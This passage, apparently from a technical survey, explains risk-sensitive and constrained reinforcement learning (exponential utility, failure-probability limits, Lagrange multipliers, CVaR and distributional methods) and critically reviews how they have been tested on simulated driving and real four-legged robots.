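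In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) try to remove this instability. In an actor-critic method, one neural network, the *actor*, chooses actions, and another, the *critic*, estimates their value. The critic lets the actor improve individual actions without waiting for the return of the whole run. The critic in R-AC, an earlier actor-critic algorithm, estimates the exponential of the return directly, which leads to the same overflow and rounding.

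Granados and Pacheco derive a gradient for an actor that always chooses the same action in the same state. The gradient depends on how the certainty equivalent Q(s, a) changes with the action, a term that contains no exponential weight. In the exact formula, states occur with altered probabilities that favour bad outcomes when β is negative, much like the adversary's odds in Howard and Matheson's criterion. The practical algorithm instead uses states from its record of past experience, at their recorded frequencies. They prove that this approximation still improves the policy if the steps are small enough, but the proof covers only policies that store each state's action separately, not neural networks.

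They then change the critic so that it estimates x = βQ instead of exp(βQ). For each recorded step, it compares x with a target y, the reward times β plus the estimate for the next state. The training rule still contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ), so they rewrite it as

eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) = exp(x + max(x, y)) × f(x, y)

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first factor can now become too large or too small. They subtract the same number from its exponent for every step in the current batch, which rescales all the updates equally, and then cut off exponents outside a fixed range. For a risk-averse agent, the largest exponents belong to the worst outcomes. The cut-off can therefore reduce the influence of a disaster, which is what the exponential was meant to emphasise.

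The changes made learning more stable. On CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart balances a pole, Granados and Pacheco tried β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The new critic learned the best policy for all four values, while a critic that directly estimated the exponential learned it for only one. A longer version of *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) adds a pendulum test in which the reward becomes noisy on one side. The new algorithm learned policies that favored the noisy side at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1. Both had high average returns, while R-AC learned poor policies.

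The main tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, that could move in either direction. Granados and Pacheco added random noise to the reward in one part of each environment, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first two robots and 7 for Ant. The noise has a mean of zero, so it does not change the average return, but at β = −1 a standard deviation of 10 reduces the certainty equivalent by 50 per step. Over ten random seeds, the new algorithm learned to spend little time in the noisy regions, and its average return was comparable to that of the other risk-averse methods. It did better than R-AC on all three robots and better than the strongest competitor on Ant. These tests measure whether a robot avoids unpredictable rewards, not whether it avoids falls or collisions, and Granados and Pacheco report no experiment on a physical robot.

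The algorithm also explores differently from the badminton learner. The actor has no σ to adjust, so Granados and Pacheco add Gaussian noise to its actions. The critic evaluates the actor's own choices with only a small, limited amount of noise, so the robot can't improve its score by exploring less. This largely avoids the entanglement that Nass and colleagues ran into, but a more negative β no longer protects the robot by reducing the noise in its movements while it learns.

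Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their remedies may not stabilise learning in every setting and that an engineer still has to tune β for each task. Their method also has no regret bound.

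## Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005: counting failures instead of spread

A robot can earn the same return on every trip and still be in danger. Suppose the delivery robot has two more routes. Route C passes an open staircase. The robot always delivers its parcel on time and earns 10, but on 30% of trips it falls down the stairs on the way back, after receiving its last reward. Route D avoids the stairs but has slow doors, so the robot earns 8 or 12 with equal probability. Both routes have a mean return of 10, but the variance is 0 for route C and 4 for route D, so a risk-averse robot chooses route C. At β = −0.1, route C has a certainty equivalent of 10 and route D has one of 9.80.

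Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, raised this objection to all the work from Heger to Mihatsch and Neuneier. They were thinking of chemical plants, where the return is the yield. They thought it inappropriate to put an explosion on the same scale, particularly if it could kill people.

Geibel and Wysotzki's main example is a feed tank that evens out an irregular inflow before it reaches a distillation column. The column works best when the outflow from the tank is 0.8, so the reward at each of 16 steps is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The level in the tank must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of 0 on every run, which is the highest possible. But the inflow is much higher than 0.8 at first, so under this controller the average level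 rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in four steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.019. The tank has about a 30% chance of being too full at that point, and about a 13% chance of being too empty ten steps later.

When Geibel and Wysotzki ran the κ rule on this task, it learned to always set the outflow to 0.8, and changing κ made no difference. This policy's return is always 0, so weighting good and bad surprises differently cannot make it less attractive. Exponential utility cannot make it less attractive either, for any β.

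Geibel and Wysotzki also made a weaker version of the objection. If an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for failing, the variance of its return is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.09 whether the agent succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. That is a problem for criteria that use the variance, including the approximation to exponential utility for small β, but exponential utility itself always ranks a higher probability of success above a lower one.

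### Risk as the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki proposed to leave the return alone and measure risk separately. The designer lists the *error states*, such as a tank that is too full or a robot inside an obstacle. A run ends when the agent enters one. The risk of a policy in state x is the probability that this ever happens:

ρ(x) = P(the agent enters an error state | it starts in x)

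To learn this number, the agent receives a second signal, which is 1 when it fails and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, the signal adds up to 1 over a run that ends in failure and 0 over any other run, so the average total is ρ. The agent can therefore learn ρ from single transitions with ordinary Q-learning, without the logarithm that makes exponential utility difficult.

The aim is to maximise the expected return V while keeping ρ below a limit ω that the user chooses. The algorithm combines the two in a weighted sum, ξV − ρ, and searches for the right weight ξ:

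1. It starts with ξ = 0 and learns the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds ω, the algorithm has found no way to meet the limit.
2. It raises ξ a little, which gives the return more influence, and continues learning until the policy settles.
3. It repeats the second step until the risk exceeds ω, and keeps a policy from before that point.

Geibel and Wysotzki call this a heuristic. For a fixed ξ and a finite number of states, they can guarantee convergence if the return and the risk use the same discount factor. Otherwise the policy may oscillate. Even when the search finds a policy within the limit, a better one may exist that also meets the limit.

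Geibel and Wysotzki first tested their method on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. One goal was next to these edges and the other was in the opposite corner. Each move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21, and the limit on risk was 13%. The policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit on two squares. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit on every square and had a value of 0.442, about 4% lower.

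Reducing the risk of failure worsened performance more in the tank. Geibel and Wysotzki trained ten controllers for each limit and tested each one on 1,000 simulated runs. The total squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.0076 with an allowed failure probability of 20%, and 0.020, or 2.6 times as much, with 10%. An optimisation method from 2002 had produced deviations of 0.0123 and 0.0484 on the same problem, but it had to fix all 16 outflows in advance, while the learned controllers could react to the level in the tank. Without this information, Geibel and Wysotzki's method did slightly better than the older one at 20% and worse at 10%. In a harder version, which also limited the concentrations of two substances, the lowest failure probability they reached was 6.2%.

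All these figures describe final policies in simulation. The limit ω applies to the final policy and does not restrict the number of failures during training.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A limit on the probability of failure is a special case of *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the agent solves

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is a separate cost and d is the limit. If c is 1 in an error state and the run ends there, the expected cost is ρ and d corresponds to ω. If the run continues after a mistake, the expected cost is the average number of mistakes per run. Eitan Altman had set out the mathematics in a 1999 book.

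In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed this as the main formalism for safe exploration. They argue that a designer who puts safety into the reward must choose a penalty without being able to check before training how safe it will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer states the safety requirement directly. The limit also stops influencing the agent once the agent is safe enough, and it can carry over to new tasks, because a robot should not hit people whatever it is building. For these reasons, they reject risk measures on the return, which they think mix up task performance with safety.

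They also object, correctly, that a fixed penalty does nothing to ensure safety during training, but setting a limit doesn't ensure it either. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the formalism does not explain how to explore without breaking the limit. To measure safety during training, they recommended reporting the average cost over the whole of training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated tasks for this purpose, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) noted that many benchmark studies had compared only the return and cost of the final policy.

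### How a multiplier enforces the limit

The usual method converts the limit back into a penalty but lets the algorithm set the size. The agent maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each run, the algorithm updates λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

where c is the cost of that run and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

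Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 on route A and 12 on route B, and that collisions, which happen on 5% of trips by route B, now count only as a cost of 1. The limit is one collision in 100 trips. Route B is worth 12 − 0.05λ, so the robot takes it until λ reaches 40. With η = 10 and λ starting at 0, a collision raises λ by 9.9 and a safe trip lowers it by 0.1, so λ rises by an average of 0.4 per trip on route B. The robot therefore makes about 100 trips and has about five collisions before it switches to route A, although the limit allows only one. After that, λ stays near 40, the robot takes route B about one time in five, and the collision rate settles at 1%.

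Real learners do worse than the robot in the example, which already knows that route B has a collision rate of 5%. A robot that has never had a collision estimates the rate at zero, so multiplying it by any λ still gives zero. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) state in *WCSAC* that an agent which knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly keep to a limit while it explores.

In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm called PPO reduced the excess over the limit at the end of training to 2.6% of what it was without one, averaged over the 18 tasks, but it also reduced the return to 24%. The safety cost over the whole of training fell only to 24.5%, though part of that was within the limit. Another algorithm, designed to enforce the limit at every update, kept 78% of the return but still had 59% of the excess. The method used to train a small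 rally car on real ground later outperformed constrained baselines.

### Exploring optimistically within a limit

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to control the harm of exploration directly. Their algorithm, COX-Q, collects data with an exploratory policy and uses the data to train a second policy. Like the algorithms of Fei and colleagues, COX-Q explores optimistically. It shifts the second policy's action in the direction where the reward might be higher, given how much the outputs of the agent's neural networks differ.

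The limit restricts this shift in two ways. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the algorithm chooses a direction in which the estimated cost doesn't rise and the estimated reward doesn't fall. It also shortens any shift that would take the predicted cost over the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and a full shift would add 4, the algorithm makes half the shift. If the predicted cost is already at or over the limit and the shift would raise it, the algorithm makes no shift.

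Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, on overtaking, an intersection without traffic lights and a T-junction without traffic lights. They trained each method for 512,000 steps and then ran the finished policy 2,000 times in each scenario. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. SACLag is an ordinary multiplier method, CAL deliberately overestimates costs, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of doing so. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

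| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACLag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions after training, and during training it had fewer than half as many unsafe events as ORAC. But CAL, which has no special exploration strategy, had fewer unsafe training events than COX-Q in all three scenarios. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so chance may explain the smaller differences. The counts also leave out the first 5,120 steps.

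No method came close to the limit. Each failure counted as 10 and the limit was 0.01 per run, which allows one failure in 1,000 runs. COX-Q failed in about 23 out of 1,000, even after training. Li and colleagues set the limit this low so that the car would stay above it during training, which let them test their rule for choosing a direction.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on predictions of cost, which are unreliable until the agent has enough data. In simulated navigation tasks where costs were rare, the networks underestimated the cost at first and the agent exceeded the limit. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle in such tasks is this underestimation, not the way the agent explores.

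### What an average can hide

A limit on the expected cost is risk-neutral about the cost, so it brings back the problem that Howard and Matheson set out to solve. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while spending an average of at most 15 steps per run in a hazardous area. An ordinary multiplier method met the limit with an average of 14.3. But in the worst 10% of test runs, the robot averaged 141.8 steps there, so these runs accounted for nearly all of the hazardous steps.

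They therefore limited the CVaR of the cost, requiring the average cost over the worst 10% of runs to stay below 15. That average came to 14.3, and the average over all runs dropped to 1.4. The robot's average return also fell, from 0.27 to −0.43. If each run ends at its first failure, the average cost is the probability of failure, so it leaves out less information. But if mistakes can accumulate within a run, a designer who has separated safety from the return may still need a risk measure for the cost.

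### Putting the damage into the return

A defender of utility functions can reply that route C looks good only because the reward leaves out the fall. If a fall subtracts 100 points, the mean return of route C drops from 10 to −20, and even a risk-neutral robot avoids it. Once the reward includes the full damage, the failures are in the lower tail of the return, where exponential utility gives them extra weight.

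Geibel and Wysotzki's own algorithm supports part of this reply. They showed that, if the return and the risk use the same discount factor, maximising ξV − ρ leads to the same policies as adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Their search for ξ is therefore a search for the right penalty, as is the search for λ. The penalty for a collision on route B came out at 40 points, but the designer only had to specify the 1% limit.

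A designer who uses a utility function has to give every kind of harm a value in the reward, including harm to other people and harm that occurs after the task is finished, in the same units as the penalty for a late parcel. The designer also has to choose β. Together, the reward and β determine how much risk the robot accepts, but that level isn't obvious from either. Suppose a safe route returns 10, a collision returns −20 and β is −0.1. The robot will accept a collision probability of up to 0.94% for a route that returns 12 without a collision, and up to 1.7% for one that returns 14.

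This flexibility is sometimes desirable. A robot carrying urgent medicine should perhaps accept more risk than one carrying post, but a fixed limit of 1% would be the same for both. Many people would prefer the fixed limit for injuries to bystanders.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that constraints still require careful design, because someone has to write the cost function. Li and colleagues tried giving collisions a higher cost than other failures. They wanted the simulated car to learn to avoid the conflict altogether, but it drove off the road to incur the smaller cost. Leaving the road may be the right choice when a crash is otherwise certain, but the car was doing it instead of learning to drive. Li and colleagues went back to a single cost for all failures.

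### Survival as an exponential utility

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) connects the two approaches mathematically. Borkar wrote the 2002 Q-learning algorithm for Howard and Matheson's long-run criterion, and the new paper uses that criterion to keep an agent out of error states.

Let s(x) be the probability that the next state is safe when the agent is in state x. The chance of staying safe for n steps depends on a product of these probabilities, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms:

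P(safe for n steps) = E[exp(Σ log s(xₜ))]

The average is over a modified process in which the agent moves only between safe states. This is exponential utility with β = 1 and a reward of log s(x) at each step. The reward is 0 if the next state is certain to be safe and negative otherwise. The exponential here only undoes the logarithm, so β = 1 does not represent an attitude to risk, although a positive β normally means risk-seeking.

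Howard and Matheson's matrix then becomes the ordinary table of transition probabilities with the unsafe states deleted. Its largest eigenvalue, Λ, is the long-run survival rate per step. If a robot has a 1% chance of failing at every step, Λ is 0.99, and the robot has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. For machines that run indefinitely, Λ is more informative than Geibel and Wysotzki's ρ. Any constant chance of failure, however small, makes ρ equal to 1 in the long run, but Λ still differs between a robot that fails once a day and one that fails once a year.

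The algorithm of Lin and colleagues learns two controllers at once. The emergency controller learns quickly and maximises survival, assuming that the other controller makes the worst possible choice. The regular controller learns more slowly and minimises the average cost of the task, using probabilities conditioned on the agent staying safe. Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's estimates converge. If every safe state has an emergency action that is certain to keep the agent safe, the final policy never enters an error state.

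They tested the method on a small grid and on a simplified car simulation with 169 safe states, repeating each experiment with 100 random seeds. The finished policies had a violation probability of zero, while two competing methods often entered unsafe states. However, one of the two emergency actions, Shield, blocks every unsafe move by design. All the methods had access to Shield, so the result shows that the new algorithm learned to use it where the others did not. An engineer would have to build such an action before getting the same protection in a real car.

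Lin and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover training. Their proof, like those for Q-learning, requires the agent to keep trying every action, including those that lead to failure. In the experiments, the emergency controller chose at random 10% of the time. With two actions to choose from, it left Shield off on at least 5% of steps, even after learning that Shield was safer. They switched this exploration off before measuring the violations.

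## Road driving and walking robots that explore in simulation

Most research on risk-sensitive driving and walking uses simulators, where a car can crash thousands of times while it learns without hurting anyone. Much of this research also uses *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of the return and not only its mean. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos set out the approach in 2017, and researchers have since also used it on a small real car.

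### Learning the whole distribution

An agent can store a distribution as a list of quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the return falls below on 10% of runs. To learn it, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1 of a small fixed step when a new result is higher than the estimate, and lowers it by 0.9 of that step when the result is lower. These changes balance when 10% of results fall below the estimate. The κ rule of Mihatsch and Neuneier also treats results above and below the estimate differently, but the size of its changes depends on how far the result is from the estimate.

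Suppose the delivery robot stores 20 quantiles for each route, one for every 5% of trips. Route A always returns 10, so all its entries are 10. Route B has one entry of −20, for the 5% of trips that end in a collision, and 19 entries of 12. The CVaR for the worst 10% is the average of the two lowest entries, which is −4 for route B.

| Trips counted | CVaR, route A | CVaR, route B | VaR, route B |
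|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | −4 | 12 |
| Worst 20% | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Worst 50% | 10 | 8.8 | 12 |
| All | 10 | 10.4 | 12 |

The last column shows the *value at risk* (VaR), the highest return among the worst trips counted. For the worst 10% of trips, the VaR is 12, so a robot that uses only this number ignores the collisions. A robot that uses CVaR chooses route A whenever the calculation includes less than the worst 80% of trips.

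An *implicit quantile network* (IQN) takes any fraction between 0 and 1 and outputs the corresponding quantile of each action's return. The agent averages the quantiles at many random fractions and chooses the action with the highest average. Fractions drawn from 0 to 1 give the mean, while fractions drawn from 0 to 0.1 give the CVaR for the worst 10% of returns. An engineer can change this risk setting after training. But if the network has learned the returns of a risk-neutral policy, the new setting makes only the current action cautious, because the predicted returns are still based on risk-neutral choices afterwards.

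The distribution describes only the randomness that the agent has experienced, so, like the earlier methods, it gives no warning of an accident the agent has not yet had.

### Why CVaR can reverse a plan

Suppose that on 10% of trips the robot finds a lift out of order. It loses 40 points on a detour and then has to choose between routes A and B. On all other trips it earns 10 points. The robot's objective is the highest average return over its worst 10% of trips, which are exactly the trips with the broken lift. Those trips average −30 if it takes route A and −29.6 if it takes route B, so before setting out it plans to take route B.

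When the robot reaches the broken lift, it applies the same criterion to the outcomes that are still possible. The worst 10% of these average −44 on route B and −30 on route A, so the robot switches from its planned route B to route A. The plan had already allowed for a broken lift, but it counted every trip with a broken lift as part of the tail and averaged over all of them, as a risk-neutral agent would. On arrival, the robot considers only the worst tenth of those trips. Economists call such a reversal *time inconsistency*.

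Exponential utility without discounting avoids it. The average that the robot calculates before setting out is

0.9 exp(10β) + 0.1 exp(−40β) E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return from the chosen route. The choice of route affects only the last factor, so the route that is best in advance is also best on arrival. With β = −0.1, the robot chooses route A both times.

An agent can also keep to a CVaR plan if it remembers its losses. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that the CVaR for the worst share α is

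max over η of E[η − max(η − R, 0)/α]

For a fixed η, this is an expected utility of the total return. Bäuerle and Rieder's method of adding the total so far to the state therefore applies, but it makes the problem larger and requires a search over η. Agents that use risk measures to choose actions commonly skip this method and apply the measure afresh at every step. In the example, doing so lowers the robot's score on its original criterion by 0.4 points, but it also prevents the robot from risking a collision just because the trip is already going badly.

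### Exploring by a risk measure

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use the learned distribution to guide exploration as well as final decisions. Their agent scores each action by

U = w E[Z] + (1 − w) VaR(Z)

where Z is the return after that action, w is 0.5, and the VaR is for the worst 10%. It chooses the action with the highest U while it collects experience, and it assumes that it will do the same later when it updates its estimates.

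They tested the method on three 3 × 3 grids. In the first, the agent can choose between two equally distant goals. One is worth about 0.3, and the other is worth about 1 on 75% of visits and −1 on the rest. In the second, wind may push the agent back on the shorter route. The third has a trap on the direct path and wind on one of the ways around it. For comparison, they trained a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

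| Grid | DQN, mean | DQN, VaR for worst 10% | Risk-sensitive, mean | Risk-sensitive, VaR for worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.30 | −1.25 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Risky transitions | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Risky grid world | 0.35 | −1.03 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

To avoid the bad outcomes, the agent gave up two-thirds of its average return in the first grid but almost none in the third. All these figures describe the learned policies. During training, the agent acted at random with a probability that fell from 100% to 1%, and U doesn't affect random actions. Théate and Ernst plot which path the policy favoured as training went on, but they don't count how often the agent fell into the trap before it learned to go round.

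VaR suits these grids because the bad reward in the first one occurs on 25% of visits, but it would fail on rarer accidents. Route B has a U of 11.2 with VaR, so the delivery robot would choose it over route A. With CVaR, route B's U drops to 3.2.

### Junctions with hidden traffic

When a parked van or a building blocks the view at a junction, a car has to decide whether to go without seeing all the traffic that might be coming. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this danger only in the reward and leaves the rest of the method risk-neutral. Twice a second, a simulated car chose between stopping, driving at 1 metre per second and driving at 5. It received a small reward for speed and a much more heavily weighted penalty for risk, calculated as if a vehicle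 were approaching at the speed limit from the nearest point hidden from its sensors.

The car gets no penalty if it can still stop at the line or would clear the crossing at least 3 seconds before the other vehicle arrives. It gets the full penalty of −1 if it can neither stop in time nor clear the crossing with more than 0.1 seconds to spare. In between, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall from 3 seconds, so a car that can no longer stop and has a margin of 1.5 seconds gets −0.27. The agent can therefore learn from a near miss before it has had a collision. The agent's knowledge of the danger comes from the designer, who specifies what a hidden vehicle might do. In the CARLA driving simulator, this agent acted more safely than a DQN penalised only for collisions and was less overcautious than a rule-based driver.

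A year later, *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) combined an IQN with a separate safety check. Before the car carries out an action, the check predicts the situation at the next decision, assuming that hidden vehicles are driving as fast as allowed, that visible ones are closer and faster than they look, and that the car in front brakes. If the car could then neither stop before the crossing nor leave it in time, the check replaces the action with an emergency manoeuvre. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty whenever the check intervenes.

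None of their policies, including the ordinary DQN, had a collision during training or testing, so the safety came from the check rather than the distribution. The distributional agent crossed 8 seconds faster on average than the DQN. It was slightly slower than a rule-based driver that always took the fastest permitted action, but needed 83% fewer interventions. The risk setting therefore affects comfort and speed, while protection from collisions depends on the assumptions behind the check. One assumption is that errors in measured distance and speed never exceed three standard deviations, which cannot be guaranteed with a real sensor.

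### Separate estimates of risk and reward

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) describe SafeDQN, their method in *How to Learn from Risk*, as "explicit risk-utility" learning, but by utility they mean expected reward. One neural network estimates that reward, and another estimates the expected number of crashes, discounted for time. The agent weighs the two with a multiplier λ, as in the constrained methods that followed Geibel and Wysotzki. The separate estimates let an engineer see whether the car rejects an action because it is slow or because it is dangerous.

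Schmidt and colleagues start the penalty λ at 100 and update it every 2,000 steps. An update after crash-free runs lowers λ by only 0.001, so it can fall by at most 1 over the 2 million steps of training. Although the algorithm can in principle find λ by itself, it therefore has no time to correct an initial value that is too large.

Researchers tested SafeDQN on six simulated stretches of road, where other drivers braked hard or changed speed at random. In five of them, the selected policies had no crashes. In the sixth, a highway, SafeDQN's policies crashed on 18% of runs, compared with 20% for an ordinary DQN and 16% for another constrained method. The safer driving sometimes had a much lower return. At the roundabout, SafeDQN had an average return of 44 and no crashes, while PPO with a fixed crash penalty averaged 118 and crashed on 18% of runs.

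These figures overstate how well all the methods perform, because Schmidt and colleagues first discarded the policies with higher crash rates from each training run and then reported the highest return among those left. They tested each policy on 100 runs, too few to check their limit of one crash in 1,000.

The risk network flagged between 81% and 96% of crashes one step before they happened, depending on the road. But on the highway, only 21% of its warnings preceded a crash. In the right-turn scenario, its warnings were least precise early in training, when the car was also crashing most often.

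### Putting safety first

When an agent's reward is a weighted sum, enough progress or comfort can make up for a collision. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) instead rank the objectives in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their agent learns a separate return distribution for each objective. It first discards the actions that are clearly worse for safety, then compares the rest on risk, and continues down the list. It ignores differences in safety that fall within a small tolerance, since otherwise the car might never move.

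The agent trained at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA and was tested at three junctions not used in training. The table shows the share of test runs that ended in a collision. The first column is for an ordinary IQN trained on a weighted sum, and the others are for versions of the ranked method.

| Traffic density | IQN | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | Ranked with CVaR, tolerance 0.4 |
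|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 21.7% | 44.8% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 40.3% | 69.2% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 51.2% | 73.8% |

The ranking helped, but the car still had a collision at more than a third of busy junctions, which is far too often for use on a road. The version that compared actions by CVaR did much worse than the ordinary IQN. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to CVaR reducing the distribution to a single number, whereas their own measure, *quantile dominance*, compares whole distributions.

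Their formula does not support that explanation. It takes the best value that any action offers at each quantile and scores an action by its average distance from these best values. No action can exceed them, so the distance is the average of the best values minus the action's own mean. When the agent subtracts one action's score from another's, the best values cancel, leaving only the difference between the means. Quantile dominance is therefore a risk-neutral comparison, and the improvement must come from the ranking and the tolerance.

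CVaR more likely did poorly because it uses only the lowest quantiles, which the agent estimates from the fewest events. Two studies of walking robots support this explanation. One found that training on CVaR was less stable than training on a measure that keeps the whole distribution, and the other found that methods that maximise CVaR directly tend to learn less from successful runs.

### Walking robots with adjustable caution

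In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation on seven kinds of terrain. The policy receives the risk setting as an input, so an operator can change the setting while the robot is walking. Instead of CVaR, they used the *Wang measure*, which gives bad outcomes more weight without ignoring the good ones. At the most cautious setting used in training, the worst 10% of outcomes receive 59% of the weight.

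They then commanded the real robot to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second. They tested each setting eight times on a 27 cm step and seven times on a 41 cm step. These counts follow from the published percentages, although the text reverses them.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm: refused, failed, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
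| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

On the high step, which the robot never managed to climb, caution prevented six of seven failed attempts. On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot failed least often, possibly because a robot that goes at a step with full force is more likely to get over it than one that hesitates halfway. With eight tries per setting, chance could also explain much of the difference.

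In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) maximized average return subject to a lower limit on the return's CVaR. They trained one policy with a limit on the worst 5% of runs, another with a limit on the worst 25%, and a risk-neutral one with PPO. All three learned on flat ground in simulation, and the researchers then tested them on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on a ramp and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath.

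On the ramp, the risk-neutral policy succeeded on 30% of tries, the 25% policy on 70% and the 5% policy on 55%. With the 5% policy, the most cautious, the robot took short steps and often did not get up the ramp. That policy did best on the grass, with 85% compared with 60% and 55% for the other two. The robot had not trained on either surface, and both cautious policies coped better with the unfamiliar ground than the risk-neutral one. The exact percentages are doubtful because Zeng and Dixit report 15 tries per policy on each surface, and most of these percentages are impossible with 15 tries.

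### A bonus for new but safe trajectories

Driving policies can also learn from recordings without a full simulator. In *ExploreVLA*, Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) first train a neural network to imitate human drivers. From camera images and an instruction such as "turn left", it predicts a path for the next few seconds and generates images of what the camera would see along the way. Its uncertainty about these images measures how unfamiliar the path is.

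In the second stage, the network proposes several paths for the same recorded scene. Each one receives a driving score between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions, making progress and driving comfortably. The reward is

score + λb if the score is above δ

score otherwise

where b is the uncertainty about the images, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, λ sets the strength of the bonus, and δ is the safety threshold. Training then makes the paths with above-average rewards more likely. A new way of driving earns a bonus only if it also scores well, so the agent has no incentive to seek out unfamiliar crashes.

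On the NAVSIM benchmark, which uses recorded drives and multiplies the score by 100, imitation alone reached 88.50. Reinforcement learning on the driving score raised this to 90.19, and adding the bonus with δ = 0.9 raised it another 0.17 points, to 90.36. With δ at 0, 0.3 or 0.6, the result was between 90.21 and 90.25. Sheng and colleagues explain that about 99% of the proposed paths already scored above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.6 or lower excluded almost nothing. Adding the bonus did not improve the measure of at-fault collisions. They give no margins of error for these small differences.

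The threshold would not make this method safe on a road, because the network still generates dangerous paths and the program withholds the bonus only after scoring them. A real car would need a reliable score for a path before driving it.

### Can simulation replace physical exploration?

Simulators keep people safe during training, and they are also fast. Zeng and Dixit ran 2,048 simulated robots in parallel for 30,000 steps each in about 15 minutes. The real robot, which receives 50 commands a second, would have to walk continuously for two weeks to take that many steps. The total is nearly 400 times the number of steps Minitaur took on its laboratory floor.

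An agent that explores in simulation learns only about the effects the simulator models. In the tests by Schmidt and colleagues, the software moved the car smoothly from one point on its lane to the next, so the car could not skid and the agent could not learn about braking on ice, however cautious its risk setting. In NAVSIM, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so the agent cannot learn that pulling out sharply makes another driver swerve. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that training on recordings gives the agent few opportunities to learn how to recover from its own mistakes. They consider simulators better suited to robotics than to driving, where the result of a manoeuvre depends on "complex scene dynamics that no existing simulator faithfully captures."

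Such gaps delay some of the harm until the robots are in use. The risk-neutral Go2 failed most of its tries on a ramp after learning on flat ground, and ANYmal failed on steps even though it had practised on varied terrain. The robots were not exploring, but their failures on real hardware still revealed what their training had left out.

Even when exploration is confined to simulation, risk sensitivity remains useful because it protects against errors in the simulator's probabilities. The CVaR for the worst 10% equals the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by making any outcomes up to ten times as likely. On route B, the adversary would raise the collision rate from 5% to 50%, which gives the CVaR of −4 shown in the table. A policy with a good CVaR in the simulator therefore still does reasonably well if accidents are several times more common in the real world. As with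 exponential utility, this doesn't protect against events that the simulator leaves out.

Zeng and Dixit trained policies in simulation, then tested them there under changed conditions. When commands reached the joints 0.05 seconds late, or the measured speed drifted from the true speed, the policy trained with a limit on the worst 5% of outcomes had nearly twice the average return of the risk-neutral policy. On a slope, or with altered motor settings, the risk-neutral policy did best. How much caution helps therefore depends on how the real world differs from the simulator, which an engineer may not know in advance.

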